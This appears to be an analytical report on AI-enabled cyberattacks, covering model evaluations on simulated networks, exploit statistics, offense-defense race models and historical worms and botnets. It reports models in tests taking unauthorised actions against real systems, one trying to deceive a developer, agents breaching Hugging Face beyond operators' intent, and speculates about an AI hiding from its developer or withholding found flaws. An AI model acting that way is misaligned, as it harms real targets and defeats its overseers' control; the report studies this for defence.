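Tests that start from a known flaw don't measure whether a model can find one. The security-testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, therefore gave GPT-6 Astra current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws, and set a goal for each. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model met 86 of the 226 goals, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 34.

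| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on Hard goals than on Medium ones. Some goals needed only a known flaw, but GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let it run commands on the server. Another let it run code inside one process of a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and under ordinary settings an attacker would also have to escape it to take over the whole browser. GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

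Irregular also ran shorter exercises, in which GPT-6 Astra's average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a monitored network is much better protected than one that relies on having few flaws.

### Simulated networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In one of them, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

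Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

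*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models on these two ranges and found that progress rose steadily each time the amount of computation per attempt was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. A failed attempt may therefore show only that the model was given too little computation.

But these networks were easy to attack. The model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

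AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. They split the accounts and machines into three separate groups, encrypted or signed the internal traffic, and installed software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. The model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research group's Windows systems.

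AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about ten weeks earlier.

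AISI's test is the strongest evidence so far that AI can get through a network whose owners have followed good advice, though the conditions still favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) lists these conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. However, it also lacked the forgotten old machines that make real networks easier to enter.

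The absence of defenders may matter most, and its effect depends on the attacker's speed. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing the intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time. The 10% is an invented figure, but the example shows why a faster model can be far more dangerous than a slower one, even if both always succeed on an unmonitored network.

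### What attackers can actually use

AISI ran these models with their safeguards disabled, which most attackers can't do. OpenAI delayed Astra in August after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says the released version refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, so the remaining 8.5% still matters. Anthropic restricts access by selling one underlying model in two forms, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

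Attackers can download open-weight models and run them without safeguards. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. But that comparison predates Mythos Preview, and nobody knows whether open models will match its jump in capability as quickly.

### 4,000 critical flaws, 240 exploited

If AI makes exploits cheap, how much attackers gain depends on how many of the unused flaws they could have been using all along. There were roughly 4,000 critical flaws in 2025, while the US government added about 240 flaws to its list of those that have been exploited. Chauvin attributes most of the gap to a shortage of labour and expects AI to close the gap.

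The two numbers describe different sets of flaws, because many additions to the government's list were published in earlier years and some are rated below critical. So the share of 2025's critical flaws that attackers had used by the end of the year was probably lower than the 6% the totals suggest. That share will rise, because the government often confirms attacks long after a flaw is published.

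The main alternative to Chauvin's explanation is that many critical flaws are impractical to use. A flaw may let an attacker crash a program but not control it, or it may sit behind a sandbox or affect a product that hardly anyone runs. The ExploitGym estimate gives this some support, because 30–40% of its flaws can't be used to run code even with the protections off.

A rough calculation shows how much that could explain. If 65% of the 4,000 critical flaws let an attacker run code, 2,600 are left. If normal protections stop half of those, and half of the rest are in products worth attacking, 650 remain. The 240 exploited flaws would then be more than a third of the usable ones, and extra labour could raise the number exploited less than threefold instead of seventeenfold. Both 50% figures are guesses, and the 65% comes from a different set of flaws. Critical flaws in web applications, for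 instance, are often easier to exploit than memory errors in a kernel.

Attackers may also have had little need for more exploits, because a criminal group that can break into enough companies with five exploits and a list of stolen passwords has no strong reason to write a sixth.

If labour was the main limit on attackers, cheap AI should raise the share of flaws they exploit. It hasn't visibly done so yet. Google counted about 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up roughly two-thirds from 11 a month in 2025, but new catalogue entries rose at least as fast. This comparison is early, because few attackers had access to the strongest models in those months.

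Chauvin's explanation is probably partly right. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited, which suggests that some flaws go unused only because no capable attacker has had time to work on them. The full factor of 17 is much harder to believe.

### Weaknesses that no software fix removes

Attackers often don't need a code flaw. In Verizon's 2026 figures, they first got in through phishing, stolen credentials or pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) in 35% of cases, compared with 31% for exploited flaws.

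Some companies' figures look far higher. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a Palo Alto Networks finding that identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins and excessive permissions, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. This doesn't contradict Verizon's figures, because Palo Alto Networks counted weaknesses that mattered at any point in an attack, while Verizon's breakdown covers only how the attacker got in. An intruder who enters through a code flaw may well use a stolen password to go further.

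CSIS also reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware. Those intrusions could still have begun with a flaw, because an attacker can enter through one and then do everything else with the victim's own administrative tools.

AI also helps attackers deceive people. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on conventional ones. North Korean operatives have used AI to invent job applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work once hired, sometimes in three or four jobs at a time. Because employers willingly give these hires logins, there is no software flaw to fix.

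Suppliers create a similar problem. A company that manages another firm's computers has legitimate access to them, and an attacker who breaks into the supplier inherits that access, even if the customer has patched its own systems. These cases can be hard to see in incident statistics, because a breach that began at a supplier may be recorded as a stolen credential.

Bad settings may be the easiest of these weaknesses for AI to find. When AISI tried several models on a test copy of its own systems, every model found problems worth fixing.

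The strongest models also seem to use simple methods. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. AISI had its own incident in July, when models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and in one case tried to deceive a software developer. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

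A capable attacker will probably use whatever works first, and an exposed password takes less effort to use than a zero-day. But weaknesses outside code tend to expose fewer organisations than flaws in code do, because each stolen password or careless setting usually belongs to just one. The exception is a weakness at a supplier, which can also expose the supplier's customers.

### Attacks with AI in 2026

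In May 2026 Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had used AI to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. According to Apostol's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*, the flaw was a logic error, which traditional scanners tend to miss because the code works as written. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw and thinks it probably prevented a mass attack.

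This made part of CSIS's argument from earlier in the year, that zero-days written by AI were a distraction from ordinary attacks, out of date. But it was one case, and most of what defenders have seen since fits CSIS's emphasis on ordinary attacks. On 3 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

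Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining automated hacking tools, made for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than those by people alone, but none of the weaknesses they used were new, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding that evasion had barely improved, although the NCSC warned future tools might be stealthier.

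The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, a week after calling the attacks unoriginal. The two statements are compatible because the November finding concerned what attackers were doing with cheap models, while the December post came out on the same day as the Zero Energy results, which show what the best models can do.

The best models have already done more than that outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, says the AI found previously unknown flaws and carried out the whole intrusion by itself. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes it as one of several incidents that year in which agents under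 test did things their operators had not intended.

Deliberate attackers may be getting closer to this level of autonomy. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. CSIS describes an earlier breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work faster but still directed every stage.

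## Whether AI defence can outpace AI attack

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so better models don't automatically favour either side. For flaws in code, the outcome depends on who finds each flaw first and how soon owners repair it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offence–defence balance" has several meanings, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the incentive to launch one. In this section, the term means how many flaws attackers can use.

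### A model of the race

Suppose programmers add v new flaws a month to some body of software. Defenders find each hidden flaw at rate d, so a flaw stays hidden from them for 1/d months on average. Repairing it on users' machines takes another T months on average. In the long run, defenders find flaws as fast as programmers add them, and the stock settles at

unfound flaws = v / d

known but open flaws = v × T.

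If v is 100 a month, 1/d is 60 months and T is 3 months, the software has 6,000 unfound flaws and 300 open ones. Now suppose AI makes defenders ten times faster at finding flaws, so that each takes them 6 months on average. After t months, the numbers are

unfound = 600 + 5,400 × e^(−t/6)

open = 300 + 5,400 × (e^(−t/6) − e^(−t/3)).

| Months after the speed-up | Unfound | Known but open | Total |
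|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 3,370 | 1,650 | 5,020 |
| 12 | 1,330 | 930 | 2,260 |
| 24 | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Long run | 600 | 300 | 900 |

The total falls throughout, but the number of open flaws rises more than fivefold in the first four months because defenders initially find 1,000 flaws a month instead of 100. In the long run, the number of open flaws returns to 300, however fast defenders search. Only quicker repairs or fewer new flaws would lower that long-run number.

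Attackers search too. If they find each flaw at rate a, they find it before defenders do with probability

a / (a + d).

In the long run, they also know this share of the flaws that defenders haven't found. Suppose attackers search less than defenders and take 600 months on average to find a given flaw:

| Who becomes ten times faster | Flaws attackers find first | Secret flaws attackers hold in the long run |
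|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9% | 545 |
| Defenders | 1% | 6 |
| Both sides | 9% | 55 |
| Attackers | 50% | 3,000 |

If attackers and defenders speed up equally at finding flaws, defenders benefit, at least for secret flaws. Attackers still find 9% of flaws first, but the number only they know about falls by 90% because defenders find each one sooner.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, repairs take three months no matter how many flaws are waiting. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a similar model but limits repair capacity. The paper distinguishes the temporary surge in discoveries when AI first searches old code from the ongoing discovery of flaws in new code.

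In the example above, the lasting flow is 100 flaws a month. If programmers and owners can repair at most 150 a month, they can keep up with that flow but not with the initial flood. The number of open flaws peaks at about 4,500 after 17 months, and the backlog takes nearly nine years to clear. If they can repair fewer than 100 a month, the backlog never clears.

Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with flaw discovery running at eight times the normal speed. Doubling repair capacity brought the damage score down to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. The network was invented, and the paper's abstract emphasises weakening the links more than these figures justify.

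Two other models lead to different conclusions about where defenders should spend more. In one example in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), when attacks are very cheap, all the extra money should go to ending break-ins faster and none to finding flaws. But *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a case in which attackers pull ahead because the discovery of flaws is too slow, even though patching improves enough. The best use of money probably depends on which stage is holding defenders back.

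The rate model also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If AI speeds up the discovery of only 80% of them, the stock of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,680 instead of 600, and 1,200 of those are hard flaws that AI does not help find faster.

It also leaves out the benefit attackers get from published fixes, some of which AI can turn into exploits within hours. This matters most for machines that nobody updates. If such a machine starts with all 6,000 hidden flaws, it keeps them, while the faster defenders find about 5,200 of them within a year. As fixes for those flaws come out, attackers learn ways into that machine.

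### When more searching helps each side

The best-known theoretical result is from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. If the two sides search independently, attackers end up with

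A × (N − D) / N

flaws that defenders don't know about. With 1,000 flaws in total, the result is:

| Flaws each side finds | Secret flaws attackers hold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 750 | 188 |
| 900 | 90 |

This is the shift from sparse to dense sampling that Chauvin describes. Attackers' collection of secret flaws starts to shrink once each side has found half of all flaws, but defenders can still be worse off than when they started. If each side began by finding 10% of the flaws, both must reach 90% before attackers are back to 90 secret flaws. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier methods found 70–80% of severe flaws. At that level, attackers who searched equally well would still have more than 90 secret flaws.

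In the rate model, attackers have no such early advantage because they begin with a collection of flaws built up over years, which faster defenders start to reduce immediately. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers begin with none. Their assumption better fits a criminal group that is new to hunting for flaws, while the rate model better fits an intelligence agency.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find, that programmers add no new flaws during the search, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. They noted that AI tools might lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders. The duplicate reports of 2026 fit that possibility but don't prove it. They thought the short-term effect of automation was unclear, but that defenders would clearly gain if they could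 find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches the less hopeful result that a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. In its model, attackers can erode the benefit of defensive AI, so they gain more from each extra investment they make as defenders come to rely on it.

### A searcher that never runs out

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, were more pessimistic about discovery. They assumed that the number of flaws found per week falls with time as

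C × t^(−α),

where t is in weeks, C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly the searcher runs out of ideas. Simple fuzzers have an α of 2 to 4. For a crowd of bug-bounty hunters, α is about 0.4.

If α is above 1, the total number of finds has a limit. With the paper's figures for one fuzzer and an α of 3, the limit is about 43 flaws, and the fuzzer finds 85% of them in its first 18 days. If α is below 1, the total keeps growing. Bounty hunters who start at six finds a week would still find about one flaw every two weeks after ten years. An AI that started at the same rate but had an α of 0.04 would still be finding nearly five a week by then.

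Lohn and Jackson concluded that such a creative AI could help attackers more than defenders by finding a steady stream of flaws for defenders to manage. They disagree with Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly about whether searchers can come close to finding every flaw. As Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, no real program has infinitely many flaws, so the formula must eventually fail. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show when that will happen.

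Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, modelled the race between patches and exploits for flaws that became public before a patch existed. With pre-AI data, the share of machines that attackers could exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because most of the delay came from owners taking time to install them. According to CSET's one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, if exploits and patches were both written instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed at day 100. Making owners install patches five times faster would cut the peak by about 25%.

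Lohn and Jackson found a similar race in phishing. In their example, a human-written campaign has at best a 28% chance of getting in without anyone reporting it. Better AI-written messages raise that chance to 84%, and an AI filter that catches a quarter of those messages brings it back to 28%. They assumed the filter's success rate and admit it may be too optimistic.

### The case for defence

Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, whereas attackers may have only the finished program. This advantage doesn't exist for open-source software, and it is shrinking elsewhere. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to become good enough to find flaws in a commercial product without its source code. Mythos Preview has already written Windows exploits without source code, though for flaws Anthropic had chosen that already had published fixes.

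Defenders can also search a program before releasing it. A quick search may then be more useful than a creative one, because the aim is to leave few flaws for attackers to find after release. This works only if developers do the search, and it doesn't help with old code. Schneier also warns that AI-written software is often full of flaws, partly because the people who request it don't understand security.

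Defence might also outpace attack because any one version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and each fix permanently removes one. Mozilla believes defenders can now find them all. But new code keeps adding flaws, and each stronger model may find some that earlier ones couldn't.

A software maker can send one fix to every customer, while an attacker has to break into each target. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox largely meets that condition, but factory controllers often don't.

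### The case for attack

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. This argument that attackers have the advantage is strong if a single flaw gives full control of an exposed machine. It is weaker if the attacker needs a chain of flaws or has to stay unnoticed for hours, because then a single repair or alert can stop the attack.

Attackers also don't have to test their work on other people's systems or coordinate with anyone. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team independently found one of the flaws the same night it learned that something was coming. Lorenc later decided to release fixed versions early, and the embargo ended more than six hours ahead of schedule. An attacker who heard the same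 hint could have started searching at once, without having to agree on timing as the defenders did.

AI could reduce the burden of testing patches. Schneier imagines AI trying out each one on a simulated copy of a company's systems. Attackers also need to take some care, since an exploit that crashes its target may give them away.

Attackers' greatest advantage may be that many targets have hardly any defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders' long-run advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model matters only if they invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations don't. Chauvin adds that small organisations with weak security were often safe only because attackers lacked the time to target them, and cheap AI removes that protection.

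*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment patched it monthly or more often. Project Glasswing also appeared to leave out major makers of industrial controllers, including Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric.

Some evidence suggests that neglected code still gets help from outside researchers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked these researchers after Glasswing companies gained access to Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. But finding more flaws helps only if somebody fixes the flaws.

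### What a head start is worth

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders strong AI tools before attackers can get them. It warned that attackers could still use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a restricted model or build their own. Glasswing is the largest test of differential access so far.

Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. After the launch, the number of flaws published by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese group. The increase was about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese companies, measured up to May. The size of the effect is uncertain because the first comparison covers more months and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules.

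The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But Mosk could measure this only for flaws that became public, and Glasswing's partners had found far more flaws than they had published. Mosk also couldn't observe whether owners installed the fixes.

Attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing companies' published flaws, but the number they exploited didn't change detectably. Attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws the companies published, and publishing such flaws lowers the share without reducing attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive and notes that any drop in zero-day attacks would take time to appear, because attackers had prepared many of those exploits before the launch.

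The head start seems to last about half a year. Britain's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. IAPS had predicted that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview by November 2026.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had already reached that level when it came out, by early September. That would make the head start about five months. But a gap of six or seven months would place GLM-5.3 closer to the best models of February or March, slightly before Mythos Preview.

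In the rate model, six months of faster searching reduces unfound flaws from 6,000 to about 2,590 but leaves about 1,560 others open. The combined total falls by only about a third in that time, compared with nearly two-thirds after a year. A six-month head start is therefore useful, but unless repair speeds up too, it ends while the number of open flaws is still close to its peak.

Defenders also have uneven access to the best AI systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefit goes to defenders who can obtain, afford and operate them, and that a foreign government can cut off their access by restricting exports. A country that loses access could face attackers with better models than its own defenders have.

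### If the strongest model is the attacker

A head start helps defenders only if they control the strongest model. If that model is attacking, or someone has stolen it, defenders have to rely on weaker ones. A single generation can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved the simulated network Zero Energy in every completed run, while its predecessor never solved it.

Earlier defensive work would still help. If the attacker finds each flaw ten times as fast as defenders do, in the long run it will know about 91% of the flaws they haven't found. That is about 5,450 flaws if defenders still take 60 months to find each one, or about 545 if they have already cut this to 6 months. The estimate of 545 is probably too low, because a weaker model can't remove flaws that only the stronger one can recognise.

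The attacker's speed would also depend on how much computing power it could get. IAPS cites tests in which ten times as much computation per attempt improved attack performance by up to 59%. An AI hiding from its developer might have far less computing power than the defenders searching for the same flaws.

Defenders could use other copies of the strongest model to search their code, but those copies might withhold some of the flaws they found. Comparing the copies' results with those of other models would catch some omissions, but not flaws that no other model can find.

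### The forecasts and the evidence since

Chauvin expects AI to favour defenders in finding flaws in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. He is much more pessimistic about live intrusions, and thinks AI may raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. Schneier also expects new software to favour defenders. He is less sure about old software, because he doubts AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, and he worries that attackers could manipulate defensive AI systems.

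Some people thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave a 50% chance that they were right. He withdrew an earlier claim that Mythos could break into "almost any computer on Earth", partly because iPhones are so hard to attack. But he wasn't strongly reassured by the lack of visible disasters, since safeguards might be working or break-ins might have gone unnoticed.

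Lambert went further in early autumn, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April. The PHP flaws and a wave of other critical disclosures followed, in what people called "Black October". By the end of the month Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Others expect much worse. Mowshowitz describes a small conference in October where many people predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. That deadline is still months away. In November, Britain's cyber agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which fits the direction of the forecast. But those attacks used familiar weaknesses, and ordinary precautions would have stopped most of them.

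So far, events fit Chauvin's difficult transition better than either extreme, though 2027 may be too early for it to end. In the rate model, the number of open flaws is nearly back to normal after two years if repairs keep pace, but the backlog lasts almost nine years if repairs are limited to 150 a month. Mozilla's quick fixes suggest that well-staffed companies could recover in close to two years. Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws makes nine years more plausible for open-source projects that depend on volunteers.

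## How much one attack can seize at once

An attacker with thousands of open flaws still has to turn them into control of many systems before the owners react. How much one attack can gain depends on its reach, meaning how many systems it compromises at once and how much those systems matter. The count of infected machines that news reports usually give is an incomplete measure of reach, because an infected machine may be of little use to the attacker.

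### From infection to lasting control

To infect a machine, an attacker only has to run code on it once. Keeping access is harder, because the code or some other way in has to survive restarts, updates and password changes. Controlling physical equipment also requires access to the right machine. Someone who takes over a receptionist's laptop can't necessarily operate the hospital's scanners. The attacker then has to keep control when owners respond by unplugging machines and restoring backups.

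Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help, infects 100,000 machines. It survives a restart on 60,000 of them, and 3,000 of those run something important, such as a payment system or a pump. Within a week of discovering the worm, owners clean nine-tenths of the 3,000. That leaves the attacker with 300 useful machines, far fewer than the headline figure of 100,000.

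### Three fast worms

In January 2003, the Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many sites began filtering its traffic within an hour, far too late to limit the spread.

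But Slammer gave its makers no lasting control. It only copied itself, and the flood of copies made it easy to detect. Cancelled flights and failed cash machines were side effects of overloaded networks. Moore and colleagues warned that a version that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have stayed dormant on all the machines it infected, and that many of them might never have been identified.

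WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours in May 2017. Each copy first checked whether a gibberish web address existed, and shut down if it did. Most of the damage stopped after a researcher registered the address.

In scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, a worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers, at most 3.6% of the world's total. Lloyd's assumed that the worm enters each company by email, and a worm that doesn't need anyone to click on anything might spread further. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, give these scenarios more weight than their own calculation that WannaCry could have infected all 400 million potentially vulnerable computers in another 13 hours if none had been patched and it had kept doubling every 1.2 hours. They think that outcome is unrealistic because once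 half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of a worm's attempts hit machines it already has, and owners meanwhile unplug and patch the others.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. Attackers released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped the machines it reached. Halstead and Righetti estimate a total of about 664,000 infections, relying on one anonymous expert's count for Ukraine. The worm entered the shipping company Maersk through a single computer running M.E.Doc and nearly destroyed all the company's data. One backup of the server that manages staff accounts survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline.

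NotPetya probably did about $10 billion of damage, but by wiping machines, the attackers also gave up any use of them.

### Botnets that last for years

A botnet is a group of infected machines that an operator controls remotely. Botnets usually keep access much longer than fast worms do. Sality, one of the oldest, ran for 23 years before investigators dismantled it in August 2026. Its operator had access to at most a million machines at once, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, says Sality infected more than 11 million devices, but The Brussels Times reports that the 11 million were internet addresses. One computer can use many addresses over the years, so a million is the better measure of reach.

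The Sality botnet was safe from the police for years because it had no central server to seize. Its infected machines passed instructions to one another. The security company CrowdStrike eventually corrupted the lists that told each machine where to find the others. This cut off more than 15,000 computers, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). If those were nearly all the machines it had left, the botnet had already gradually shrunk by more than 98% from its peak.

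Cheap consumer devices make larger botnets possible. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) describes one that spanned more than 200 countries. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) warned that whoever controlled that many machines could flood networks with traffic, steal or corrupt data, and cause subtler disruption. These are serious powers, but they don't amount to control of a bank or an army.

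### One trusted update

A compromised supplier can also spread an attack through its software updates. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid code in an update to Orion, a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government found that the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, about 0.6% of the customers who had installed the update. The intruders stayed hidden for most of the year, until the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

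The intruders probably held back because each further intrusion took work and risked exposing the rest. AI could do much of that work, but each extra intrusion would still add to the risk of exposure.

An accident in July 2024 gives a better idea of how far one update can reach. CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the update had already affected 8.5 million machines, 37 times as many as WannaCry infected in seven hours. The machines were set up to accept the update, so it didn't have to find or exploit a flaw.

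The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*), less than 1% of all Windows computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Hospitals, banks and broadcasters all had trouble. Microsoft told Computer Weekly that the effects were so broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

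Recovery took anywhere from a day to weeks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights on the Friday but had largely recovered by Saturday, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024). CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs that protect customers' machines, were back online after six days. Foley (2024), in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, expected the full clean-up to take weeks or months.

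An attack that crashed 8.5 million machines, as CrowdStrike's accident did, would probably take longer to recover from, because CrowdStrike knew the cause within hours and nobody was trying to undo the repairs. But the accident also shows that a mass disruption is hard to hide, so an attacker who wanted to keep control of that many machines would have to avoid crashing them.

### What makes reach larger or smaller

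Shared software lets one exploit work in many places, and automatic updates spread a supplier's mistakes as fast as its fixes. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited for reports, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Cloud services concentrate risk in a similar way. Thousands of companies may depend on one provider's management software, so a flaw there could expose them all, though the provider can also fix it for all of them at once. Shared identity systems, which decide who may log in to what, concentrate risk inside a company. An intruder who controls the identity system can open nearly everything connected to it. A company that loses the system may be unable to restore anything else, which is why Maersk's surviving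 server in Ghana was so valuable.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get from one entry point. Lloyd's assumed that a worm infects 10–20% of the computers in most affected companies. Some attacks have spread much further, such as NotPetya, which infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. But such cases become known because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to the typical company.

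Attackers also become easier to notice as they spread. If each infected machine has a chance p of exposing the attack on a given day, and n machines are infected, the chance that somebody notices that day is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

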